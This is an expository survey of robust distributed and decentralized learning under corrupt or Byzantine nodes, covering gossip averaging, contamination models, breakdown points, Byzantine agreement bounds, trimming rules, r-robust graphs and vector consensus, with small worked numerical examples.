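# Robust distributed learning when some nodes are corrupt and each node sees only local data

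## What each node sees and what corruption can mean

Distributed learning means training one statistical model on data spread across many machines. The data stay where they are because they are too large to move or because they are private, like photographs on a phone or hospital records, and the machines exchange only model parameters or suggested changes to them. Robust distributed learning is the study of how far such training can still succeed when some machines are broken, hold corrupted data or are controlled by an attacker. It builds on the work of computer scientists, who worked out in the 1980s when processors can reach agreement even though some send false messages, and of statisticians, who have studied since the 1960s how to estimate a quantity when part of the sample is bad.

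Each participating machine is a node. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) divides the field by whether the nodes have a coordinator. It warns that some authors use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably and others reverse them, so this report uses "server setting" and "network setting" instead. In the server setting, one trusted machine receives and combines the messages from all nodes. In the network setting, there is no such machine, and each node combines only the messages from its neighbours, the nodes it has links to. Engineers give up the server mostly because it is a single point of failure and because, as *Distributed and Stochastic Optimization Methods with Gradient Compression and Local Steps* (2021) explains, it slows communication by having to collect so much data in every iteration.

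### Gradient steps, with and without a server

A model is a list of parameters, x, and a loss function measures how badly the model fits some data. Node i can compute only its local loss fᵢ(x), the loss on its own data. The gradient of fᵢ points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction improves the fit. In each round of training in the server setting, the server sends the current x to every node. Each node computes the gradient of its local loss at x, usually on a small random batch of its examples, and returns it. The server then averages the gradients and moves x a small step against the average.

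A single corrupt node can set that average to any value. Suppose M nodes take part and the gradients of all but the corrupt one sum to g. Yang and colleagues point out that the corrupt node can make the server use a chosen gradient g′ by sending M·g′ − g. For example, if three nodes send 1, 2 and 3, the fourth can make the average −10 by sending −46, because (6 − 46)/4 = −10. To do this, the corrupt node must know the other gradients and send a conspicuously large gradient, which the server might detect.

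A node that follows the prescribed algorithm is an honest node. Since the local loss of a corrupt node may mean nothing at all, the goal of training leaves it out. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, define the target as the x that minimises the average loss over the set H of honest nodes,

f_H(x) = (1/|H|) · Σ fᵢ(x), summed over i in H.

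Nobody in the system knows which nodes belong to H.

Without a server, each node keeps its own copy of the model, xᵢ, and training alternates between a gradient step on the local loss and an averaging step that draws the copies together. *Theoretical Analysis of Primal-Dual Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Decentralized Optimization* (2022) writes one of the most popular methods in a single line:

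xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − α∇fⱼ(xⱼ)).

Here j runs over node i and its neighbours, α is the step size, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to one. Every node takes a gradient step, sends the result to its neighbours, and replaces its copy with a weighted average of its own result and theirs. In *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) average first and then take the gradient step.

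The averaging half of the method is gossip: repeated averaging in which each node moves its vector towards those of its neighbours. In the notation of Gaucher and colleagues, where wᵢⱼ is now the weight of the link between i and j and η sets how far a node moves in one round,

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ).

Agreement through local exchange was studied before it was used in machine learning; *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing* (2010) names Tsitsiklis among the early authors on the subject. *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues, 2006) uses "gossip" more narrowly, for schemes in which a node contacts one neighbour at a time and both take the mean of their values.

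Four nodes, A, B, C and D, are connected in that order in a ring, and each hears only its two neighbours. They hold the numbers 0, 4, 8 and 12. With every link weight equal to 1 and η = ¼, a node's new value is half its old value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. In the first round A moves to 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, B to 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, C to 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 and D to 6 + 2 + 0 = 8. The total stays at 24, because on every link one end gains what the other loses, and the four nodes close in on the true average, 6, although A and C never exchange a message. *Enhancing Parallelism in Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) sets out the general result that, if the averaging weights are symmetric and sum to one at each node, repeated gossip on a connected network approaches the average exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on how well connected the network is.

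Now let D keep its number and repeat 12 in every round, while A, B and C carry on as before.

| Round | A, B, C, D when all four follow the rule | A, B, C when D stays at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 0, 4, 8 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 8 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 6, 5, 8 |
| 3 | 5.5, 5.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 7.25, 6, 8.25 |
| 10 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 10.6, 10.0, 10.6 |
| 30 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 11.9, 11.9, 11.9 |

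The honest nodes' own average is 4, but all three end at 12. D no longer loses what A and C gain from it, so it influences the other nodes without being influenced by them. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that even when the honest nodes take gradient steps, they all converge to the fixed value, whatever their data, provided that a path leads from the stubborn node to every other node and that the step sizes shrink to zero, as in the standard convergence proofs. With a constant step size, the local gradients keep shifting the honest nodes' values, and the theorem does not apply. The 12 does not stand out as the −46 did in the server example, because D held that number to begin with.

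It might even be a truthful number. A value that never moves is suspicious, but a node that starts at 12 while its neighbours hold 0 and 8 may simply have different data. The name for such differences among honest nodes is heterogeneity, and the usual measure, ζ², is the mean squared distance of the honest nodes' gradients from their average gradient:

ζ² = (1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f_H(x)‖², summed over i in H.

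The ring is a simple example because averaging is itself a small training problem. If node i has the loss ½(x − aᵢ)², where aᵢ is its starting number, the x with the lowest average loss is the average of the numbers. If only A, B and C are honest, ζ² is (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7. If D is honest too, ζ² is 20. When the honest nodes' numbers are more spread out, a wider range of false messages can look honest.

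### From bad samples to false messages

Statisticians first treated corruption as a property of data. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) takes Huber's contamination model as the classic case. In this model, most observations come from the distribution of interest P and a share ε comes from a distribution Q that the adversary chooses, so the analyst receives draws from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. The adversary chooses Q without seeing the sample and can only add points to the sample.

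*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a harsher model. All n observations first come from P. The adversary then inspects them and replaces up to εn of its choice with arbitrary points. Being able to remove points matters as much as being able to add them, since deleting the largest honest values shifts the sample without adding anything unusual to it. The oblivious adversary in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) falls between these two models. It may alter observations but must decide which ones, and how, before seeing their values.

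This ranks adversaries by what they may do, but a higher-ranked adversary does not always do more damage. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* reports sharp separations between oblivious contamination and adaptive contamination, in which the adversary sees the data first. But *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) derives an equivalence between Huber's model and its adaptive variant, and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) sets out to show that adaptive models are essentially no stronger than oblivious ones for choosing between two hypotheses. How much the adversary gains from seeing the data seems to depend on the task and on what one counts as equivalent.

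A poisoned node runs the algorithm correctly, but on data that someone has tampered with. Suppose that D's true number in the ring is 4 and an attacker has changed it to 12. If D then gossips as it should, the four nodes settle on 6 instead of 4, because the change of 8 is averaged over four nodes. The stubborn D sent the same first message but pulled every node to 12. By the definition above, a poisoned node is still honest, so work on poisoning has to restate the goal as the average loss of the nodes with clean data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) treats poisoned data and arbitrary misbehaviour as separate threats, and its subtitle states that arbitrary misbehaviour does more harm to generalisation, a model's accuracy on data it was not trained on. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies a narrower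 case, in which the attacker changes only the labels on the training examples.

A node that abandons the algorithm can send any value, but the medium may still restrict it. Over radio, every neighbour in range receives the same transmission. Sundaram and Gharesifard call a node malicious if it sends one false value to all its neighbours, and the stubborn node is the simplest example. *FedSharp* (2026) uses a broadcast setting in which corrupt nodes know all the honest models and may collude. Some replace their model with random numbers. Others behave honestly for the first 20 rounds, then send the honest mean with a large shift in a single parameter. The channel adds separate noise on every link, so two receivers get slightly different copies of even an honest broadcast.

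Over separate wires, a corrupt node can also tell different neighbours different things, which removes the last restriction on it. Such a Byzantine node may send anything, may know everything, and may collude with other corrupt nodes. Suppose D tells A in every round that its number is 12, and tells C that it is −4. Gossip then drives A to 8, B to 4 and C to 0. They stay there because A's value is midway between 12 and 4, B's between 8 and 0, and C's between 4 and −4. Their average, 4, happens to be exactly right, but they are as far apart as when they began. A Byzantine node can therefore prevent agreement altogether, whereas the stubborn broadcaster only chose the value the others agreed on.

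The name comes from a 1982 problem in which the generals of a Byzantine army, some of them traitors, must agree by messenger whether to attack. Yang and colleagues recount the problem and its result that no method protects the loyal generals once a third of all the generals are traitors. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so a guarantee that holds against a Byzantine node also covers a node that is stubborn, has poisoned data, or has crashed and fallen silent. *FedSharp* does assume, however, that corrupt nodes cannot forge identities or invent new ones. Without some such rule, a single attacker could pose as any number of neighbours, and a bound on the number of corrupt nodes would not limit the attack.

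### Counting corrupt nodes

With a server, the extent of the corruption is described by a single upper bound, typically a crude one, on the number of corrupt nodes. On a network, the same bound is called F-total, meaning that at most F nodes in the whole network are corrupt. Sundaram and Gharesifard also use a local bound, calling corruption F-local if no honest node has more than F corrupt neighbours. Every F-total set is F-local, but an F-local set can contain far more than F nodes. In a ring of twelve nodes where every third node is corrupt, each honest node has exactly one corrupt neighbour, so the corruption is 1-local although four nodes are corrupt.

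Counting corrupt neighbours treats all links alike, but gossip can give them different weights. Gaucher and colleagues therefore add up the weights of each honest node's links from corrupt nodes. The largest total is the Byzantine weight b. If every link has the same weight w, then F corrupt neighbours give b = F·w, and the measure reduces to the local count.

None of these numbers shows where the corrupt nodes are. In the ring of twelve with link weights of 1, suppose four corrupt nodes occupy every third place. The honest nodes then form four separate pairs, and any message between pairs must pass through a corrupt node. If the four corrupt nodes are side by side instead, the eight honest nodes form an unbroken chain. In both arrangements, no honest node has more than one corrupt neighbour, and b = 1. To capture the difference between the remaining graphs, Gaucher and colleagues pair b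 with the algebraic connectivity μ2, the second smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian of the honest nodes' graph (the matrix with each node's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative of each link's weight elsewhere). It is zero when the graph is disconnected and small when the graph is easy to cut in two. Here μ2 is 0 for the four pairs and about 0.15 for the chain of eight. A given network may thus be safe or hopeless with the same number of corrupt nodes, depending on where they are, and an attacker who can choose which nodes to take over will choose the more damaging arrangement.

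### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest share of corruption at which a method loses all guarantee. For an estimate from a finite sample, Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define it as the smallest fraction of the observations that one has to replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. For example, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and median of 4. Replacing the 6 with 1,000 raises the mean to 202.8 but leaves the median at 4. Replacing two numbers can move the median, but only within the range of the originals. If the 2 and the 3 both become 1,000, the median is 6. An adversary who replaces three numbers can give the median any value. The mean therefore breaks down at 1/5 and the median at 3/5. For n numbers, the median's breakdown point is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, and no estimator that shifts along with its data has a higher one.

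Some papers, including Loh's *Robust statistics* (2023), report the largest corrupt share that an estimate survives. By this convention, the same mean scores 0 and the same median scores 2/5, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which convention each one uses.

The breakdown point, which Loh calls a very rough notion, marks the level of corruption at which an estimate becomes worthless. It doesn't measure accuracy below that level. For normally distributed data with variance 1, Kamath gives the median's error as at most a constant times (1/√n + η), where n is the number of observations and η is the share that have been replaced. More data shrinks only the first term. Diakonikolas and Kane show that every estimator has an error of order η in this problem, even in Huber's model and with unlimited data. Simple rules are less accurate for models with many parameters. For example,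 the median taken separately in each of d coordinates can be wrong by a multiple of η√d.

### A whole sample or a few messages

All of this assumes an analyst who holds the entire sample. In Diakonikolas and Kane's definition, the algorithm receives all n points, at most εn of them false. A server is in nearly the same position. It has one message from every node and a bound on how many are corrupt, but because the nodes are heterogeneous, the honest messages need not resemble draws from a single distribution.

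A node on a network receives messages only from its neighbours. Ten corrupt nodes among a thousand are one per cent, far below the median's breakdown point, but if three of the ten are among one node's five neighbours, they control the median of the five messages it receives. The node cannot tell that most of its neighbours are corrupt. It may not even know the shape of the network, as Boyd and colleagues note of sensor and peer-to-peer systems.

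Local information causes trouble even when no node is corrupt. In the earlier ring, the nodes start with 0, 4, 8 and 12. If all four are honest and each replaces its number with the median of its own and its two neighbours' numbers, they hold 4, 4, 8 and 8 after one round. Further rounds change nothing, because A and B each have two 4s and an 8 to choose from, while C and D each have two 8s and a 4. The median of all four starting numbers is 6. Plain gossip also produces 4, 4, 8 and 8 after one round, but it then converges to 6.

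## Agreement among nodes that hear only their neighbours, 1980 to 2013

The four honest nodes on the ring got stuck on two different medians because each saw only part of the network. Computer scientists first studied agreement on an easier network, where every node has a link to every other, but with a stricter goal that all honest nodes reach exactly the same decision. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) reduces the problem to sending a single order. A commanding general sends "attack" or "retreat" to each of his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The three had already published the one-third limit on traitors in 1980, and Lamport recalls in a note on the 1982 paper that they wrote it mainly to give the problem its new name.

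The proof starts with three generals, one of them a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things by sending them different orders.

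The same limit holds for larger armies, which need at least 3f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors. If some method let 3f generals withstand f traitors, three generals could run it by each playing the parts of f generals. One traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would protect three generals from one traitor, which is impossible. The bound applies only if traitors can misreport what they heard. If the generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, the loyal ones can agree however many traitors there are.

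Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can withstand one traitor among them, meaning the loyal lieutenants still agree on an order. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he holds. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each of the others still has two copies of the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants hold the same three orders and make the same decision. With more traitors, the lieutenants must also relay what others relayed to them, which takes many more messages. A single order among seven generals, two of them traitors, takes 156.

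### Approximate agreement

Nodes that hold real numbers, such as clock readings or sensor measurements, often need only nearly equal values. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, therefore set two weaker requirements. Agreement means that the honest nodes' final values are within a chosen ε of one another. Validity means that each of those values lies between the smallest and largest of the honest nodes' starting values. Without validity, the nodes could satisfy agreement by all outputting zero.

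Settling for approximate agreement does not reduce the number of nodes needed. Lamport and colleagues had already shown that 3f generals, f of them traitors, cannot agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes. If they could, they could solve the original problem of exact agreement by letting 1:00 stand for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat".

The weaker goal allows a much simpler method, without relaying. In each round of the algorithm by Dolev and colleagues, every node sends its number to all the others, discards the f smallest and f largest of the numbers it holds, and averages a selection of the rest. With at least 3f + 1 nodes, the gap between the largest and smallest honest values at least halves in each round, so a gap of 12 falls below 0.01 within 11 rounds. With more than 5f nodes, a variant works even in an asynchronous network, where nodes cannot tell a very slow node from a dead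 one. In such a network, no algorithm that is certain to finish can guarantee exact agreement, even with a single faulty node.

### Trimming on an incomplete network

All of this assumes a complete network. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, establish exactly which other networks support this kind of rule. Their links may run in one direction only, and f is the largest number of Byzantine nodes in the whole network, the number called F in "F-total". In each round, every honest node follows four steps:

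1. It sends its current value on all its outgoing links.
2. It receives one value on each incoming link.
3. It sorts the received values and discards the f smallest and the f largest.
4. It takes the plain average of the remaining values and its own, and adopts the result as its new value.

The node never discards its own value. The rule needs no knowledge of the network beyond the node's own neighbours and the number f.

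Trimming can leave some false values in place, but it limits their effect. If a false value remains, the node has discarded f values below it and f above it. At most f − 1 other values are false, so each discarded set contains at least one honest value. The remaining false value therefore lies between two honest ones, and the new average cannot leave the range of the honest nodes' values.

In an example network with f = 1, every pair of the five nodes, A to E, is linked except D and E. Node C is Byzantine. To keep the others from agreeing, in every round it tells A and B that its value is −100 and tells D and E that its value is 100.

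| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4.67 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.67 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 12 | 8 | 6 |

In round 1, A receives 4, −100, 8 and 12. It discards −100 and 12, and averages 4 and 8 with its own 0 to get 4. D receives 0, 4 and 100, keeps only the 4, and averages it with its own 8 to get 6. The gap between the largest and smallest honest values falls from 12 to 4 and then to 1.33, and further rounds bring all four honest nodes to 4.8.

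The honest nodes' average was 6. C cannot push the result outside the range from 0 to 12, but it can move the result within that range without violating validity. If C sends −100 to everyone, the honest nodes settle on 4, and if it sends 100 to everyone, they settle on about 7.7.

### The partition condition

A node can ignore f neighbours, since all of them might be corrupt, but among f + 1 neighbours at least one must be honest. Vaidya and colleagues base their condition on this threshold of f + 1. For two groups of nodes A and B with no member in common, they write A ⇒ B when at least one node in B has f + 1 or more incoming links from nodes in A.

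Now divide all the nodes into four groups, F, L, C and R. F has at most f nodes, L and R have at least one each, and C may be empty. Agreement is possible only if, for every such division,

C ∪ R ⇒ L or L ∪ C ⇒ R.

Some node in L must have at least f + 1 incoming links from C and R together, or some node in R must have at least f + 1 from L and C together.

To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose some division violates it. Every node in F is Byzantine and the others are honest. The nodes in L start at 0, those in R at 10, and those in C anywhere between. The nodes in F send −1 to L, 11 to R, and numbers between 0 and 10 to C.

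Consider a node i in L. It receives 0 from its neighbours in L, −1 from at most f nodes in F, and numbers between 0 and 10 from at most f nodes in C and R. Two explanations fit these messages:

- The neighbours in F are corrupt. All the honest values that i has received are then 0 or more, so by validity its new value must not be below 0.
- The neighbours in C and R are corrupt. The honest values are then 0 and −1, so its new value must not be above 0.

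Node i cannot tell which explanation is true, and the only value valid under both is 0, so it stays at 0. If i has no neighbours in F, or none in C or R, its honest neighbours may all hold 0, and it must again stay at 0. By the same argument, every node in R stays at 10. The nodes in C receive only numbers between 0 and 10 and stay in that range. The next round therefore starts under the same conditions. The nodes in F repeat their messages each round, so L and R stay 10 apart for ever.

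This proof does not depend on trimming. It applies to every rule that computes a node's next value from only its current value and the latest messages, and that always stays within the range of the honest values. No such rule works on a network that fails the condition, although a method that uses information from earlier rounds or relays messages might.

The condition is also sufficient for the four-step rule to work. At any moment, the honest nodes can be split at the midpoint of their range into a low half and a high half. The condition ensures that influence spreads from one half to every node in the other. Some node in the other half has f + 1 links from the first half, so it joins that group. The enlarged group then has f + 1 links to another node, which also joins, and so on until every node has joined. Each node that joins must move towards the group. Trimming removes only f values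 from each end, so it can discard all f + 1 of the group's values only by taking some from each end. Either one of the group's values survives, or the surviving values lie between values from the group.

If this takes l rounds and α is the smallest weight that any node gives to a value, the gap shrinks to at most 1 − αˡ/2 times its previous size over those rounds. In the five-node example, α is 1/3 and l is at most 3, so the gap is guaranteed to shrink by just under 2 per cent every three rounds. The actual gap shrank by two thirds in each of the first two rounds, so the formula is enough to prove convergence but is a poor estimate of its speed.

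Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in Part II of *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, restate the condition in a form easier to picture. However one deletes up to f nodes, and then up to f further incoming links at each remaining node, as trimming might effectively do, the rest of the network must contain exactly one source, meaning a group whose members can all reach one another and receive nothing from outside. If there were two sources, each could keep its own value for ever. The single source must also have at least f + 1 nodes, so that it always outnumbers the corrupt ones.

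### Two consequences for the size of the network

The 3f + 1 bound follows from the partition condition. If there are 3f nodes or fewer, one can divide them into F, L and R with at most f nodes in each, and leave C empty. No node in R can then have incoming links from f + 1 nodes in L, and no node in L can have them from f + 1 nodes in R, because each set has at most f nodes. This violates the condition, so the number of nodes n must be greater than 3f.

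Each node also needs at least 2f + 1 incoming links if f is at least 1. Suppose node i has only 2f. Let L contain only i, put half of its neighbours in F, and put everyone else in R. Node i then has only f incoming links from R, and no node in R can have f + 1 incoming links from L, because L has only one node. The ring of four fails this test even for f = 1. Each node has only two neighbours, and trimming discards both their values, so no node ever changes its own value.

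In an asynchronous network, a node cannot wait for every message, because a corrupt neighbour may never send one. The partition condition then requires 2f + 1 links instead of f + 1, so every node needs at least 3f + 1 incoming links. The network needs more than 5f nodes, as did the asynchronous algorithm of 1986.

### Robust graphs

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues independently reached similar conditions in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). They too were looking for a property that lets new information enter a group of nodes that already agree. A graph is r-robust if, of any two disjoint non-empty groups of nodes, at least one contains a node with r neighbours outside its group. A single node must have all r of these neighbours. Ten nodes with one outside neighbour each do not help, because each can discard that neighbour's value as possibly corrupt.

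The five-node network above is 3-robust because any two disjoint groups of its nodes include one with at most two members, and every group of one or two nodes contains a node with at least three neighbours outside the group.

The local rule that LeBlanc and colleagues studied is the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. Of the received values larger than its own, a node discards the f largest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It discards the f smallest of those below its own in the same way, then takes a weighted average of the remaining values and its own. Suppose f = 1 and a node at 12 receives 0, 4 and 6. The four-step rule discards both 0 and 6, whereas W-MSR discards only the 0, since no received value is larger than 12. The node can safely keep more of its neighbours' values because its own value is honest and can serve as one end of the range.

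W-MSR brings the honest nodes to agreement on any (2f + 1)-robust graph, even if the corruption is only F-local (with F = f). Consider two groups, the honest nodes with the highest values and those with the lowest. One group, say the highest, contains a node with at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside it. At most f of these are corrupt, which leaves at least f + 1 honest neighbours with lower values. The node discards at most f lower values, so it keeps at least one from an honest neighbour, which pulls its own value down. 2f-robustness is not always enough, because W-MSR fails on some 2f-robust graphs (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022, *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience*).

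Corrupt nodes are easier to withstand when they can only broadcast, sending the same value to every neighbour. For up to f such nodes in the whole network, *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the exact condition as (f + 1, f + 1)-robustness. For any two disjoint groups, either every node in one of them must have f + 1 neighbours outside its group, or at least f + 1 nodes in the two groups combined must. Because a corrupt node sends only one value, it can be placed in the proof's high or low group along with the honest nodes. Of any f + 1 nodes with enough outside neighbours, at least one is then honest and changes its value.

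LeBlanc and colleagues defend the validity requirement with an example close to machine learning. If each node starts from the value that minimises its own loss, any value within the range of the honest nodes' starting values estimates the best common value to within a bounded error. An adversary who could push the result out of that range could make the total loss arbitrarily large. In this example, the nodes use their losses only at the start. Researchers began to combine trimming with repeated gradient steps only in 2015.

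### Why connectivity is not enough

A network's connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal disconnects it, is the usual measure of how well it withstands failures. Tseng and Vaidya (2012), in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, recall the classical result that a network with two-way links can reach exact agreement despite up to f corrupt nodes if and only if it has at least 3f + 1 nodes and its connectivity is greater than 2f. Every pair of nodes without a direct link then has 2f + 1 separate paths between them. A sender can send its message along all of these paths, and the receiver can trust the majority version because corrupt nodes can spoil at most f of them. This requires the nodes to know the network's layout and forward one another's messages.

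Trimming without relays requires more than high connectivity. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, describe a network made of two complete groups of equal size, in which each node also has one link to a partner in the other group. With ten nodes in each group, the connectivity is 10, which is enough for relaying to withstand four Byzantine nodes. Suppose all the nodes in one group start at 0, all those in the other start at 10, and every node trims with f = 1. Each node receives nine values equal to its own and discards the one that differs, so no node ever changes its value, although all twenty are honest. The graph is only 1-robust, because no node in either group has more than one neighbour outside it. The ring that froze at 4, 4, 8 and 8 under the median was a smaller example of the same failure.

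Regular, well-connected networks can also fail in this way. A hypercube of dimension d has 2ᵈ nodes, each with d neighbours, and its connectivity is d. Vaidya and colleagues note that if the cube is split in half along any dimension, each node has only one link to the other half. A ten-dimensional hypercube, with 1,024 nodes, therefore fails the partition condition even for f = 1.

Such graphs are exceptions among random ones. Zhang and colleagues consider networks of n nodes in which each pair has a link with probability p, independently of the others. As n grows, almost all of these networks become r-connected once p passes

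(ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n)/n,

and they prove that r-robustness appears at the same threshold. With a thousand nodes and r = 3, enough for f = 1, the formula gives an average of about 11 neighbours per node, though it is exact only in the limit of large networks. Checking a particular network is much harder. Deciding whether a given graph is r-robust is coNP-complete for every r of 2 or more, so nobody expects to find a fast method that works for all graphs. Designers can instead build a robust network from the start. In the construction by LeBlanc and colleagues, one begins with a small r-robust graph and gives every new node links to at least r existing nodes. Finding the sparsest robust graphs is a research subject of its own, as in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024), and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) still calls the general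 structure of r-robust graphs an open problem.

Limited relaying narrows the gap between the partition condition and the condition for full relaying. Su (2017), in *Defending Distributed Systems Against Adversarial Attacks*, lets each message travel up to a fixed number of links and derives the exact network condition for every such number. It reduces to the partition condition when the limit is one link, and to the condition for full relaying when the limit is the length of the longest path in the network that never revisits a node. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, extend W-MSR with the same kind of relaying and find that it then works on networks with fewer links. However, more relaying gives nodes more messages to send and check.

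### From numbers to vectors

A model has many parameters, so the nodes must agree on a vector. The obvious approach, trimming each coordinate separately, keeps every coordinate within the range of the honest values but can produce a vector that is not a mixture of the honest vectors. Suppose three honest nodes hold the probability vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a Byzantine node linked to all of them sends (0, 0, 0). With f = 1, the first node receives three zeros for its first coordinate, keeps one of them, and averages it with its own 1 to get ½. For each of the other two coordinates it receives a 1 and two zeros, discards the 1 and one zero, and stays at 0. It now holds (½, 0, 0), and the other nodes' vectors shrink in the same way. All three converge to (0, 0, 0), which is not a probability vector and so cannot be a mixture of the honest ones.

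Vaidya (2013), in *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs*, therefore requires that every honest node's vector stay in the convex hull of the honest starting vectors in every round. The convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to one. For single numbers, it is simply the range from smallest to largest. For vectors with d coordinates, Vaidya proves that this kind of memoryless algorithm needs at least

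n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1

nodes, even on a complete network.

In two dimensions, the bound implies that four nodes cannot tolerate one Byzantine node among them. Suppose the three honest nodes hold vectors P, Q and S, which form a triangle, and the Byzantine node sends each of them its own vector back. The node at P then receives Q, S and a copy of P. Q might have come from the Byzantine node, in which case the known honest vectors are P and S, and the new vector must lie on the side PS. If S came from the Byzantine node instead, the new vector must lie on the side PQ. The two sides meet only at P, so the node stays there. The other two honest nodes stay at their corners for the same reason, and the three never agree.

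In d dimensions, the triangle becomes a figure with d + 1 corners. A node at one corner must allow for a corrupt node at any one of the other d corners, and each possibility confines it to the face opposite that corner. These faces meet only at the node's own corner, so it must stay there. With f corrupt nodes, the proof puts up to f honest nodes at every corner, which shows that agreement is impossible with (d + 1)f honest and f corrupt nodes. Agreement therefore needs at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes, which is the familiar 3f + 1 for d = 1 and 1,000,003 for a model with a million parameters and f = 1.

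Vaidya's algorithm for sufficiently dense networks relies on Tverberg's theorem that any (d + 1)f + 1 points in d dimensions can be split into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point. Since at most f of the points are false, at least one group contains only honest points, so the shared point lies in the convex hull of the honest points. Each node finds such a point for every subset of (d + 1)f + 1 vectors it has received, and averages these points with its own vector. The proof requires every node to have at least (d + 1)f + 1 incoming links, which is 1,000,002 in the same example. In more than one dimension, Vaidya's necessary and sufficient conditions differ, so a somewhat sparser network may be enough, but the lower bound on the number of nodes still applies.

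The number of nodes needed grows with the dimension because validity requires the nodes to stay in the convex hull of the honest vectors. Missing links do not explain the growth, since the bound holds even on a complete network. Agreement alone does not explain it either, since nodes that may leave the hull can trim each coordinate separately and agree in any dimension with 3f + 1 nodes on a complete network. Vaidya's proof uses honest vectors that differ by at most 2ε in any coordinate, where ε is the error that the nodes may have at the end. Leaving the hull slightly would do almost no harm in that case, but it would still violate validity. Later training methods avoid the bound by requiring only that the nodes stay close to the honest average.

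## Optimising when no node can verify another's objective, 2015 to 2021

When nodes only had to agree on a value, any value between the honest nodes' starting values was acceptable, so a corrupt node gained little by lying about its own. In training, the nodes must find the x that minimises the average loss over the honest nodes, and changing a single node's loss can move that x. Each node's loss comes from data that only it can see, so the others may be able to check whether it follows the algorithm, but not whether its data are real.

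### A false loss that nobody can detect

Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that any algorithm that finds the exact minimum of the average loss when all nodes are honest is vulnerable to a single corrupt node. That node can make all the others converge to any value it chooses, and no test can detect it. A corrupt node that sends the same number in every round may be detectable, but a more careful one need not be. The theorem covers losses that are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima) and have bounded slopes, but are otherwise arbitrary.

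To force the result x̄ in the proof, a corrupt node adds up the slopes of all the honest losses at x̄ and chooses a convex loss with exactly the opposite slope there. The slopes cancel, so x̄ minimises the sum of the honest losses and the chosen one. The corrupt node then follows the algorithm faithfully, as if the chosen loss were its own. An honest node could have had that loss, so every message is the same as in a run without corrupt nodes, and in such a run the algorithm must output x̄.

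Take three honest nodes, A, B and C, with losses ½(x − aᵢ)² and minimisers 0, 4 and 8. Their average loss is lowest at 4. A fourth node, D, wants the result to be 20. At 20 the honest slopes are 20, 16 and 12, which add up to 48, so D needs a loss with slope −48 there. The loss ½(x − 68)² has that slope, and the average of 0, 4, 8 and 68 is indeed 20. To get 1,000 instead, D would claim a minimiser of 3,988. (These slopes grow without limit, but one can flatten each loss far from its minimiser to satisfy the theorem's condition, and the result stays the same.)

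More links, relayed messages or unforgeable signatures do not help, because they protect against a corrupt node that sends different information to different nodes, whereas D sends the same information to every node. A trusted server would not help either.

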